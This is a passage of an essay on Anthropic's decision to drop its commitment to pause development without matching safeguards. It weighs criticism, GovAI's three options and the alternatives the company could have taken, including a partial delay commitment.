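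Critics complained early in 2026 that Anthropic's lobbying favoured transparency and never asked for a rule that would force it to stop. That complaint has become weaker. In November Amodei proposed a law against training more capable models without matching safeguards, and he notes that a White House accord now encourages other companies to admit embedded evaluators. But the Roadmap's two policy goals deal with evaluators and the pace of development, and neither would give companies the classified threat assessments and specialist help they probably need to defend against the strongest states.

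Anthropic has done least to make up for what people lost by relying on its commitment. It can't give them back years of their careers, but it could publish a frank account of what its staff told people about the pause and who at the company doubted it would happen. It could also let employees who joined because of the commitment leave without losing money. Karnofsky has a private document on when he thinks a unilateral pause would be right, and says he may adapt it for publication, as Habryka has urged him to do. The published document would not replace a commitment, and Karnofsky speaks only for himself, but it would give people something more definite to plan around than the current assurance that the company is free to pause.

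Nolan reported in November that Anthropic faced growing criticism from the AI safety community, which it had once counted as its closest ally. Some of that criticism would have come anyway, but people who feel misled have little reason to trust the next policy, even if it is more realistic than the last.

### GovAI's three options

According to GovAI, Anthropic had three options once it concluded that it couldn't provide the safeguards:

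- keep the commitment and actually pause
- keep the commitment, but use the escape clause to go ahead
- drop the commitment, explain why, and introduce other measures

GovAI preferred an open revision to a pause or the use of the escape clause. If Anthropic had paused, it would have fallen behind and, in its own view, lost its ability to do safety research. The escape clause would have given it a reason to claim that its models added little to the overall risk, even when they added a lot. By revising the commitment openly, Anthropic at least told the public the truth. GovAI's researchers reacted badly to the change at first but came to see the Risk Reports and the Roadmap as valuable compensation.

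An honest revision is better than a promise that the company secretly intends to break, but honesty doesn't replace the missing protection. A coach firm that phones a choir in good time to cancel has treated it better than one that says nothing, but the choir still has no way to get to the concert. Many of the people Anthropic's safeguard was supposed to protect have never heard of the company and will never read a Risk Report.

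GovAI's objection to the escape clause also applies in part to the policy that replaced it. Anthropic may still justify going ahead partly on the grounds that rivals pose similar risks, so it has a reason to understate the risk its own models add. Requiring approval by the board and the Trust makes understatement harder, but the old clause could have required the same approval.

The preference for open revision also depends on a prediction that Anthropic would not have kept its commitment. That prediction may be sound, but it is about what the company was willing to do. It can justify the public in making other plans and is a good reason for Anthropic to be honest, but it doesn't release Anthropic from what it owed.

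Anthropic could also have kept part of the commitment. It could have explained that it would not pause for years on its own, but still promised to delay any model that crossed the threshold for a fixed period while outsiders examined its security. The six-week delay it announced in November shows that it could have kept a promise of that size.
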